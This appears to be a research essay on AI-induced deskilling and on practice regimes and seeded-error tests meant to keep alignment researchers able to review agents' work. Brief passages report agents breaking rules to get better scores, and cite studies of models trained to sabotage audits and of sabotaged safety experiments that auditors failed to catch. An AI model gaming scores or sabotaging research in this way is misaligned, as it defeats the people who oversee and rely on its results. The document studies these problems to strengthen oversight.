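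None of the engineers knew Trio beforehand, so their low scores can't reflect a lost skill. But they took the quiz minutes after the task, and the gap might shrink with months of ordinary use. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial in which 120 students took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

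### Students who practised with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. For mathematics practice, one group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a second used a version that drew on teachers' input and offered hints instead of solutions, and the rest had only their textbooks and notes.

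Practice grades were 48% higher with the chatbot and 127% higher with the guided tutor than without AI. On an exam without AI, the chatbot group did 17% worse than students who had practiced without AI. The tutor group did about as well as those students, with no detectable improvement despite its higher practice grades. The tutor differed from the chatbot in more than one way, so the trial can't show how much of the difference in their exam results came from the hints.

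Students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This makes never-skilling more worrying, because people who don't know they lack a skill won't ask for training.

Other students have learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a July 2026 study, students who studied without AI improved by 1.02 standard deviations in one session, and those with access to AI improved by about a quarter more. A smaller gain remained a week later. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, but excluding known violators still left an effect of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the violations were identified. Fan reports that the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts, and that those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they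 had to work without it.

### What people asked the AI to do

Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern when they watched recordings of the engineers' screens. They sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How the engineers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Minutes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
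| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Relied on the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as the engineers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Those who asked only conceptual questions made many errors but fixed them on their own and still finished faster than most.

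The trial doesn't show that asking for explanations protects people from the harm. The engineers chose how to use the AI, and the ones who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with. Shen and Tamkin also drew the line between high-scoring and low-scoring patterns after seeing the quiz results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) therefore treats the average harm in this trial as causal and the differences between patterns as descriptive. The weakest group is tiny but still interesting, because its members asked the AI whether the code was right, which is close to what a reviewer who relies on an AI monitor does.

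Fan separates the kind of help a system offers from how much of the thinking a person does. Researchers, including Bastani's team, have randomized the kind of help, but no trial that Fan reviews has randomized how much of the thinking people do. The kind of help doesn't determine this, since people can read hints passively or check a complete solution line by line. In one trial that randomized the help, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations. In another, with 329 students, AI feedback that told them what to change led to far more revision than prompts that only asked them to reflect, and beginners often didn't know what to do with the prompts. A new researcher may likewise need more than an instruction to think harder.

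Customer-support workers apparently kept some of what they learned from AI. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Lindsey Raymond of more than 5,000 workers. About 1,300 of them had a tool that suggested replies during live chats. With the tool, workers solved 14% more problems an hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained up to 35%. When the tool broke down, workers who had been using it still did better than those who never had. Their chats during breakdowns were 15 to 25% shorter than before they had the tool, and the improvement was greater for those who had used it longer.

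This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. Breakdowns were rare, and the customers who called during them may have had different problems. For individual chats, the researchers could measure only length, so they don't know whether workers solved problems as well without the tool. The most skilled workers gained little from AI, and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

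Workers who followed the suggestions closely from the start stayed faster during breakdowns, while those who often ignored them were no faster than before. This looks like the reverse of the classroom result, where taking answers from the AI did harm. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, suggests that feedback explains the difference. A worker who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts, while a student who copies a solution may skip the practice. Another likely reason is that a worker can reuse a good reply in the next chat, but the answer to one mathematics problem doesn't help with the next. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

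If feedback is what matters, alignment researchers can probably learn some things from AI more safely than others. They can copy an agent's way of organizing an experiment and soon see whether it works. But if they accept its interpretation of the result and that interpretation is wrong, they may never find out.

### Giving up sooner

AI can also affect people's performance in tasks they already know how to do. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three short experiments with fractions or reading comprehension. Some participants could use the AI model GPT-5 until it disappeared without warning before the last three questions. Others worked without AI throughout. Participants could skip any question, and wrong answers didn't reduce their pay. The table shows results for the last three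 questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The check therefore removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which probably left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues instead used a test before the practice session. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. Fan puts the harm at about 0.42 standard deviations,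 but that figure comes from the reading experiment. The second fraction experiment, the largest of the three, gives 0.20.

The AI users may have solved fewer problems because they tried less hard, or because they were less warmed up, since the others had just worked through the practice problems themselves. A session of 10 to 15 minutes can't have made adults forget how to do fractions. In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in solved problems, and extra wrong answers account for the rest. Skipping looks like reduced effort, but wrong answers could come from either less effort or less warm-up.

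Here too, how people used the AI mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%. But the people who had ignored the AI solved 89%, well above the 77% solved by the group that never had it. They were probably more able or more motivated from the start, although three easy questions beforehand had shown no significant difference. Self-selection could also explain some of the advantage of asking for hints.

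Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI solves problems in seconds, people come to feel that working unaided is slow and hard. People who always get help may also never find out what they can do alone. The experiments didn't test either explanation. Participants also answered the last questions immediately after losing the AI, so the effect might disappear within an hour.

Some longer-term evidence comes from 3.2 million interactions recorded on an online learning platform. Fan reports that after the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily answer. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. FutureEd quotes one of the researchers, Rismanchian, who fears that the same "cognitive surrender" is happening in writing and science. The study compares periods before and after ChatGPT, so other changes in schools could have contributed.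 It also can't easily separate students who had stopped trying from those who had never learned the material. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2025 survey in which adults said that AI made tasks at work easier and that they left more of the problem-solving to it. The survey recorded their impressions and didn't measure their abilities.

Less persistence would be a serious problem for reviewers, because the first few checks won't catch a well-hidden flaw. A reviewer used to quick answers might know how to find a flaw in a study but stop looking too early.

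### Accountants who lost their software

Few studies have looked at whether office workers lose skills they once had. One is *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), which examines a Finnish company that replaced a highly automated accounting program after using it for more than a decade. The program, which did not use AI, calculated how equipment and other fixed assets lost value over time. This is difficult in Finland because the amounts in a company's accounts can differ from those in its tax return, and mismatches build up over the years. The new system left most of these calculations to the accountants.

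One accountant had done the work by hand before the company adopted the program, and had since lost some of the skill. Another had started with the program and never learned the manual work, which is a case of never-skilling. Lenharo writes that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, but that describes only the first. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, but only three had used both systems, and nobody had tested their skills before or after the change.

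The case is more useful for showing how a loss can stay hidden. The old program had made one necessary adjustment that the accountants didn't know about, so they couldn't ask for it in the new system. The company left it out as a "luxury feature". The accountants discovered the omission a year or more later, when the balance sheet figures didn't match. A laboratory could make the same mistake if its agents routinely performed a check that no researcher knew about and their replacements didn't.

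The old program had a help function that explained its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened it. They also got little from training on changes in tax law, because they knew the program would handle the changes. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on skill loss in accounting, argues that reliance on automation makes both workers and their employers complacent. Workers then pay less attention to what the system does, neglect their own knowledge and check the output less carefully. Because the system usually works, they and their managers may not notice the decline.

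The accountants recovered by studying the regulations, rebuilding the old program's tax form in a spreadsheet and writing manuals for one another. They also took courses and paid the program's makers for help with the hardest cases. They could do this because the rules were written down and someone outside the company still understood them. The same may not be true of experienced alignment researchers' judgment.

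### The paradox of supervision at Anthropic

Workers at the AI companies are probably the most like alignment researchers. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some described losing the incidental learning that comes from working through a problem. One pointed out that people who debug a hard problem themselves learn how the whole system works, because they also read documents and code that don't help to solve it, and that they do less of this reading when Claude takes them straight to the fault.

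Supervising Claude takes skills that people may lose by relying on it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", and it is Bainbridge's argument applied to code. One employee worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to code alone. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognized as a problem. A senior engineer who had learned to program without AI expected that a junior one would need deliberate effort to keep improving. Some senior staff said junior colleagues now asked them fewer questions. A few employees were already doing occasional tasks without Claude to keep up their skills.

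Others thought the loss acceptable. One was certain their engineering skills were fading, but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". Another had lost only less important skills, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well. A third expected programming would never return to how it was before AI.

The accountants' experience suggests that skills can come back. But the accountants learned from a balance sheet that something was wrong, and reviewers often get no such signal.

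Programming has probably changed for good, but what supervisors need to know is still an open question. Some employees compared AI to higher-level programming languages, which freed most programmers from managing a computer's memory. Programmers could forget those details because the software that handles them follows fixed rules and generally does what programmers expect. The agents in Anthropic's own trials sometimes broke the rules to get a better score, so their supervisors can't rely on them in the same way.

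The survey can't show how much skill anyone had lost. Employees weren't anonymous, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to respond. More than half said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to Claude. Agents now make much more delegation possible, so their answers may understate today's problem.

### From learning a library to judging a study

None of these studies measures how well alignment researchers evaluate research. Shen and Tamkin's quiz comes closest, because it tested whether people could read code and diagnose errors. But its questions had known answers and concerned a small library that the participants had just used. A reviewer has to find flaws in a whole study, often without knowing whether there are any.

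The trials could also understate the risk to newcomers. Most of the participants used a chatbot while working on a task themselves, whereas a new alignment researcher may have agents that design, run and interpret the entire experiment. That leaves the researcher fewer chances to learn from mistakes. But the researcher has months to ask questions and study the results, while the engineers had 35 minutes and were told to work quickly.

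People can also misjudge an AI's work without having lost any skill. Tsipursky describes a trial in which 758 consultants worked on realistic business problems. Researchers chose one problem because the AI would handle it badly, and on that problem consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Reviewers face the same risk whenever an agent gives them a convincing but mistaken conclusion. Practising without AI would maintain their ability to work out the answer, but they also need practice at rejecting wrong answers that an AI has written.

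## How researchers could keep practising

Nobody has shown how to keep people skilled at work that AI does for them. In Scientific American, Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish colonoscopy study, says there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Researchers could try six practice regimes, planned schedules of hands-on work meant to keep a skill. The evidence for these regimes comes mostly from students, doctors and nurses, and nobody appears to have tested any of them on working researchers.

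### Six practice regimes

The most direct approach is to set aside a fixed share of working time for hands-on projects. A researcher picks a question that takes a few weeks to answer, such as whether a published method for reducing sycophancy also works on a different small model. They then design the experiment, write and debug the code, and interpret the results with little or no AI help. The researcher practises nearly every skill a reviewer needs, except weighing dozens of studies at once. Computing can be as cheap as it was in the August study, so the project mainly requires the researcher's time, though agents could do it much faster.

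Hands-on projects won't help much if researchers drop them whenever a deadline approaches, or keep choosing ones they find easy. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends unaided tasks that get steadily harder. It also cites research on expert performance to argue that practice must include feedback and a conscious effort to improve. A researcher working alone on an open question may get little feedback, so a colleague should review the project as critically as they would review an AI agent's work.

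Researchers can also reproduce selected AI results by hand. They read the question and the method description, but not the agent's code, and rebuild the experiment at the smallest scale that could still show the effect. If their numbers differ from the agent's, they find out why. This trains them to see how experiments go wrong, and sometimes it will expose a real error, which makes up for some of the time spent.

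Published papers omit failures, and Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the papers also omit much of the practical knowledge behind successes, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a result looks too clean. They are writing about the natural sciences and what AI models trained on papers lack, but human readers miss the same knowledge. Reproducing an experiment can also miss errors, because a faithful copy of a bad method gives the same bad answer, as a rerun of Google's experiment would have done. A reproduction should therefore end with a second measurement that could contradict the first.

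A much quicker way to practise is to write down a prediction before seeing the AI's answer. The reviewer reads how an agent set up its experiment, then records the result they expect, how confident they are, and the flaw they think most likely. They open the results and the AI reviewer's verdict only after that. This takes perhaps 15 minutes and trains people to notice surprises and choose what to doubt. Mitchell and colleagues call it pre-commitment and recommend it because people who see an AI's recommendation first tend to drift toward it. The written predictions also leave a record that others can audit.

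The closest evidence is on retrieval practice, which means recalling material from memory instead of rereading it. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies in which testing beat restudying by 0.50 standard deviations, and a second meta-analysis in which it beat other ways of studying by 0.61. According to *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions*, retrieval practice also helps with complicated material such as physiology. But these studies mainly tested whether people remembered what they had been taught, while a reviewer has to judge something new. If the AI's result is wrong and nobody notices, the exercise could also train the reviewer to predict the AI's mistakes, so reviewers should score their predictions against independently checked results whenever they can.

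Exercises on past studies with known flaws avoid that problem, because someone already knows the answer. A colleague removes the verdict from an old study and hands over the write-up, code and data. The reviewer has two hours to say what is wrong, if anything, how to confirm it, and what the study supports. The reviewer gets feedback the same day, unlike in ordinary reviewing. Some of the studies should be sound, or reviewers will learn to object to everything. Zhou and Tao's misplaced probe would make a good case.

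These exercises resemble training in a simulator. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 meta-analysis in which medical simulation combined with deliberate practice beat traditional clinical training for specific skills. The main drawback is the preparation, since someone has to find and check each case, and a reader can use it only once. Laboratories could reduce this work by keeping records of their failed experiments. Such records can be valuable. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on chemists' unpublished failures chose new experiments better than experienced chemists did.

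Under rotation, researchers alternate between periods of doing research and periods of reviewing it. A month of hands-on work allows a more ambitious project than scattered afternoons, and a reviewer who has just spent a month debugging will have fresh memories of what can go wrong. But handovers take time, and fewer people are available to review. The review periods also can't be too long. In the earlier practice model, a researcher would lose nearly a quarter of their skill after three months without hands-on work if forgetting is slow, and about three-quarters if it is fast.

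Finally, researchers can use AI for explanations but not solutions. They can ask what an error message means or how a statistical method works, and get a hint after trying a problem themselves, but they can't ask for code, an analysis or a verdict. This takes less time than working without AI and probably suits newcomers best, since they often can't get started alone.

The evidence for explanation-only use is mixed. In the Turkish school trial, the tutor that gave hints largely avoided the chatbot's harm but did not detectably improve exam scores. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill was more closely related to how much they had reasoned for themselves than to how often they had asked for help. The paper suggests having people attempt a problem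 first, delaying help and giving partial hints. But people chose how much to reason, so the stronger solvers may simply have reasoned more.

Talking a problem through with an AI may not be enough either. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study of dialogue with an AI. Participants judged more accurately with its help, but their accuracy before getting help did not detectably improve from session to session. Their accuracy on new items they judged just after using the AI declined over the weeks.

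Explanation-only use also depends on self-control, because the same assistant will supply the whole solution if asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people delegated less of their thinking to an AI assistant when they received feedback on that thinking. It also says that no earlier study had measured how people perform without AI after using designs that help them regulate their AI use. Laboratories that want researchers to use AI only for explanations may do better to configure the assistant to withhold solutions than to rely on self-control.

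### How often people need to practise

Spreading practice out usually works better than cramming it into one session. In *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, Mawson and Kang (2025) pooled classroom studies with more than 3,000 students. Students who returned to the same material after at least a day scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than those who studied it all at once (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.77). That would move a typical student to about the 71st percentile of the group that crammed. Mawson and Kang also cite research that found the best gap between sessions to be about 10 to 20% of the time people need to remember the material, or about a day for something they need to remember for a week.

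Spaced repetition can help working professionals too. Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025) summarizes a trial with 16,751 family physicians in which it improved learning and brought the doctors' confidence closer to what they knew. More accurate confidence would be valuable for researchers, who may not notice their skills fading. But *Spaced education in medical residents* reports a small trial in which emailed reminders gave hospital residents no overall benefit. Only first-year residents made fewer mistakes on the material in the reminders.

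There is less evidence on hands-on practice. *Surgery and technical skill decay* concludes that surgeons in training keep skills better when they space their practice, but it does not identify a best interval, and the groups it compares had at most 24 people. The clearest comparison of intervals comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which people practise on a manikin that scores them. In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 475 nursing students to four sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart. The table shows average scores before training began in the first and fourth sessions. The pass mark was 75.

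| Time between sessions | Chest compressions, first session | Chest compressions, fourth session | Ventilation, first session | Ventilation, fourth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 62 | 90 | 18 | 88 |
| One week | 55 | 88 | 16 | 85 |
| One month | 55 | 83 | 18 | 78 |
| Three months | 60 | 81 | 23 | 68 |

All the students held a CPR certificate, yet their average score on the first test was a fail, so a certificate evidently doesn't guarantee that someone still has the skill.

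Students with shorter gaps between sessions did better in the table, but they were also tested sooner after practising. The last test came one day after practice for those who trained daily and three months after for those who trained quarterly. The table therefore doesn't show which group would have remembered more a year later. It does show that people can improve with only one session every three months, though three sessions that far apart did not bring the average for ventilation, the harder skill, up to the pass mark.

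Once people have a skill, they may be able to practise less often. *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between people who retrained after three months and those who retrained after six. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR retraining for children's care, found that as little as two minutes a month might help, but that frequent sessions can lead to high dropout and cost.

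Judging a study has neither the fixed steps nor the immediate score of CPR, so these intervals can't simply carry over to research. The safest inference is that several short sessions in a quarter will maintain skills better than one annual workshop. Newcomers probably need the sessions closer together than experts do.

### The aviation regulator's advice

*Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives airlines detailed advice on keeping pilots in practice. The circular is not law, and airlines may meet the underlying legal requirements in other ways, though separate rules make some of the training maneuvers it lists compulsory.

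The circular advises airlines to encourage hand-flying on ordinary flights, at least sometimes for the whole departure and arrival. Pilots should practise with different parts of the automation off. They might fly by hand while the flight director shows them where to steer, or leave the autopilot on and control the engine power themselves. A research laboratory could similarly let an agent write the code one week while the researcher interprets the results, then switch off the coding agent the next week. Researchers would find out which part of the work they can no longer do alone.

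Pilots should also practise when the risk is low. The circular tells captains to consider the weather, traffic, time of day, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft before deciding to fly by hand. Researchers could similarly practise on small models and on questions where a mistake would do little harm, rather than on the evidence for an imminent release decision.

The FAA circular recommends training and testing pilots to the same realistic end point. Suppose the trim, which holds the nose at a steady angle, starts to move by itself and won't stop. An exercise that ends once the pilot has steadied the aircraft leaves out the diagnosis, the checklists and the landing, so the FAA wants pilots to continue until they are on the ground. Reviewers often stop too early in the same way. In both training and tests, a reviewer who spots a suspicious number should go on to find the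 cause, choose another measurement and rewrite the conclusion.

One part of the circular conflicts with the idea of setting aside a fixed share of time for practice. It warns airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless they have validated scientific evidence for them. The circular draws on the FAA's *Recommendation 16-9* from 2016, whose working group knew of no evidence for any specific target.

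Fixed practice hours are easier to defend in research than in aviation. A quota might push a pilot to fly by hand in bad conditions with passengers on board, but a researcher can postpone a practice session at almost no risk. The greater danger is that researchers will postpone it indefinitely. A laboratory could fix the number of hours for the quarter and let researchers choose the days. But it should treat the number as a guess to revise, because the evidence for any particular target is no better in research than it was in aviation.

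The FAA bases its advice on studies of accidents and incidents, which can't show how much practice would have preserved a skill.

### What employers can change

Practice will not help much if researchers return from it to a queue of work that leaves no time for judgment. Mitchell and colleagues propose measures for organizations that deploy AI agents, covering fatigue as well as skill. Employees would regularly do their underlying task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it, learn which errors to expect from an agent, and train to recognize when their attention is slipping. To limit fatigue, organizations would require breaks and use shifts to spread long or high-stakes reviews over several people.

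The list also covers incentives. Reviewers of an agent's work should have the expertise to judge it and should not benefit from its approval. Employers should stop rewarding the volume of work approved and reward careful review instead. For an alignment team, this would mean that the researcher who hopes to publish an agent's result is not its only reviewer, and that finding a flaw counts as an achievement even when it delays a project.

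Besides asking the reviewer for a prediction first, the agent's interface could let them decide whether to see the AI's opinion, or ask them at an important step what evidence would change their mind. It could also group related actions, so that the reviewer judges a complete piece of work instead of approving dozens of fragments. Software can check whatever needs no judgment, which leaves the reviewer more attention for the rest.

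Employers can also monitor the reviewers. If review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if reviewers request further information less often, they may have stopped reading closely. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and offering reviewers who miss them a break, a rotation or retraining. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

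Mitchell and colleagues assembled these measures from earlier research and added a few of their own, but haven't tested the combination. They think no single measure is enough. Breaks, audits and planted errors still work after a reviewer's judgment has declined. However, they don't teach anyone to recognize a bad experiment, so they can complement practice but can't replace it.

### Who already does this

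No AI company, alignment fellowship or university appears to have published a program that requires alignment researchers to spend a set amount of time on hands-on work. The Anthropic employees who did occasional tasks without Claude chose to do so.

The nearest example is *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*, which applies to one research group at Columbia University. Members must write the first draft of everything, from papers to chat messages, without AI. They must also know their work well enough to answer a colleague's first reasonable follow-up question without consulting an AI assistant. The head of the group says that drafting without AI can expose errors, because a student who writes out the mathematics and then finds that the code does something else has found either a bug or a misunderstanding.

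The policy protects writing and understanding but not experimental skill. Students are expected to use agents for coding, and the policy sets no practice hours or tests. But an alignment team could adopt the follow-up rule immediately with almost no effort, and it would quickly reveal which researchers had only read an agent's summary.

### Obsolete skills and familiar failures

One objection to this practice is that it may preserve skills nobody needs. The Columbia policy concedes that some skills its author loves, such as "mucking with tensors" (working directly with the arrays of numbers inside a model), may become less necessary. A researcher who spends a day a week writing routine code by hand could end up good at something that agents do well.

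The objection is right about some tasks, and laboratories should drop those. Gan and Gan point out that people can keep the ability to check work without keeping every task that once taught it. Designed exercises can replace some of these tasks, if people learn as much from the exercises. A laboratory should judge a practice task by how much it helps researchers review work. Tracing a strange number back through the data, the training program and the scoring probably helps a lot, even if an agent could do it faster, while remembering the exact commands of a software library probably helps little. Researchers should also practise on current models and methods, just as pilots train on the aircraft they fly.

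Nobody knows which parts of hands-on work support good judgment, so a laboratory that cuts too much of it could lose the part that matters. In an essay on teaching quantitative methods, Heiss argues for deliberately adding difficulty, and worries about both students and experienced researchers who mostly review AI output. Until someone has tested the alternatives, it seems wise to keep some debugging in every researcher's schedule.

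The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that people who rehearse familiar failures may get better at handling those failures but not new ones, as Casner and colleagues suspected of the pilots they studied. The FAA warns in its circular that well-known exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill, and accepts that no airline can train pilots for every malfunction.

Research on learning suggests that practising one task helps mainly with similar tasks. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis which found that retrieval practice improved transfer by 0.40 standard deviations compared with restudying. But *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* explains that such gains appear on closely related material and rarely, if ever, in an unrelated field. In one of its examples, students who had practised filling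 in one missing word of a statement about the nervous system later did better when a different word was missing. By analogy, a reviewer who has practised spotting leaked test questions may spot other kinds of leak, but may be no better at noticing that ten papers depend on the same doubtful theory.

Laboratories can reduce this problem but not remove it. They can use a new case each time, draw on many kinds of flaw, and include some studies without flaws. Reviewers can practise general habits, such as asking what a number measures and what else could have produced it. Hands-on projects and reproductions also help, because they produce errors that no instructor planned. But even the most varied collection contains only flaws that someone has already found. If future agents make kinds of mistakes that no one has noticed before, practice may leave reviewers better prepared, but this is not guaranteed.

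### A sample quarter

The following schedule is for an experienced alignment researcher who now spends most of the week directing agents and reviewing their work. It takes 104 hours over 13 weeks, or a fifth of the researcher's time at 40 hours a week.

| Weeks | Task | AI help allowed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Start one small experiment (5 hours a week) | Agent may write code, but not design the experiment or interpret results | 20 |
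| 5–8 | Continue the experiment (5 hours a week) | Explanations and hints only | 20 |
| 9–12 | Finish and write up the experiment (5 hours a week) | None | 20 |
| 1–12 | Predict the result before two reviews a week (15 minutes each) | None until the prediction is written | 6 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | Judge a past study with its verdict removed (2 hours each) | None | 12 |
| 5, 11 | Reproduce one AI result by hand (8 hours each) | None until the reproduction is finished | 16 |
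| 13 | Take an unfamiliar problem from question to conclusion in one day, then go through it with a colleague | None | 10 |

The total is a judgment, but it isn't excessive. Gan and Gan report that US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active license, which comes to 56 or 60 hours. Operators work these ordinary shifts with the plant's automation running, so the hours indicate a rough scale for researchers' practice, not the right number. In the practice model, eight hours a week preserved most of a skill only if forgetting was slow.

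The experiment gets more than half of the time because it is the only task in which the researcher works with a design for weeks and finds out what was wrong with it. AI help decreases in stages, which follows the FAA's advice to practise with different parts of the automation off. *Recommendation 16-9* likewise suggests that pilots refresh basic maneuvers before attempting harder ones. The first four weeks are not full practice, since an agent writes the code, but they let someone who is out of practice start with the design. The experiment should use a small model, and no product decision should depend on it.

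The past studies come every two weeks because of a rule that the gap between sessions should be 10 to 20% of the time a lesson needs to be remembered. For a lesson meant to last three months, that is about 9 to 18 days. The rule comes from research on memory, so it is only a rough guide for judgment. The studies should come from different areas, and perhaps one in three should be sound, without the researcher knowing which.

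The researcher should reproduce two results, one chosen because it matters and one drawn at random from work that has already passed review. The random choice guards against a habit of checking only what looks suspicious. The researcher shouldn't choose both for convenience, since results that are awkward to reproduce may be the most instructive.

The last week applies the FAA's principle of a realistic end point. The researcher gets a question from outside their usual area and has to produce a conclusion that someone else could act on. The two hours with a colleague matter as much as the day's work, because they provide the feedback that practice needs. The exercise can show what to work on next quarter, but one day's work is too little to measure anyone's skill.

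Two researchers could follow the schedule together and review each other's experiments, which would bring some of the benefit of rotation without moving anyone to another job. Someone who has only reviewed work for a year or more would do better to start with a month of full-time hands-on work. A newcomer has no earlier skill to refresh, so they need to spend more time on hands-on work, perhaps half of every week, with explanations available throughout.

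A laboratory that could spare only two hours a week could keep the predictions, the past studies and one reproduction, which add up to 26 hours. This would keep the quickest feedback in a quarter of the time. But without the experiment, the researcher would mostly practise finding other people's mistakes and would have little chance to learn from their own.

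## How to tell whether reviewers have lost skill

Seeded-error testing is the most direct way for a laboratory to check whether its reviewers are keeping their skills. Someone gives reviewers a mix of sound studies and studies with known flaws, then counts how many flaws they find without AI help. Airports and medical journals have run similar tests for decades, and their experience shows how to run them and what can go wrong.

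### Signals that can hide a decline

Asking reviewers how good they are won't reveal much. Most of Gillen's pilots knew that their skills had slipped but not by how much, and students who had used AI overestimated what they had learned. People are also poor at telling whether they have found a problem. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to audit AI safety experiments, some of which a researcher had sabotaged. After 90 minutes, the median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54% for the sabotaged experiments and 40% for the others.

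Approval rates don't show whether reviewers have lost skill, because they count decisions without showing which ones were right. Suppose 10 of 100 studies are flawed. One reviewer rejects eight flawed studies and two sound ones, while another rejects two flawed studies and eight sound ones. Both have an approval rate of 90%, and the second reviewer's mistakes may never be discovered. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the same difficulty in radiology, where a patient whose disease the doctor missed may leave the clinic without anyone learning of the error.

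A reviewer and an AI can miss the same share of flaws together even as the reviewer gets much worse. Suppose the AI misses 30% of flaws, the reviewer misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If a better AI later misses 10% and the reviewer misses 60%, together they still miss 6%.

Published results on auditing often don't show how well people can audit without AI. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging evidence that a person and an AI together can catch saboteurs, at least those that make no effort to hide, but it doesn't show what the person could have done alone. The comparison with 28 researchers by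 Chen and colleagues doesn't show how well people find flaws on their own either, because it tested how well they propose methods.

### Building a test

A seeded error is a known flaw placed in material under review to measure whether reviewers find it. The person preparing the test, who can't also take it, lists the kinds of flaw that matter, such as leaked test questions or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, and then collects real examples or plants new ones. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a trial in which researchers planted ten errors in each of five published papers, following a set list of topics in statistics and research methods. They chose older papers that the hospital residents taking part were unlikely to have read.

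The flaws should vary in difficulty, like the 180 errors in machine-learning papers that *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used to test AI systems. They should also include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers, which together found 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People add the most where AI reviewers fail, so a laboratory should pay particular attention to how well its staff find flaws that AI tends to miss.

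AI models can write the flaws, but many of their attempts are unusable. *FLAWS* (2025) describes a collection of errors that AI models inserted into papers from a machine-learning conference. When the researchers tried the same method on other areas of computer science, only 7% of the errors from GPT-5 and 32% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro passed filtering. Two experts then checked a sample of 24. At those rates, producing 100 usable flaws would take roughly 300 to 1,400 attempts. Generating them would cost little, but paying experts to check the results would be expensive.

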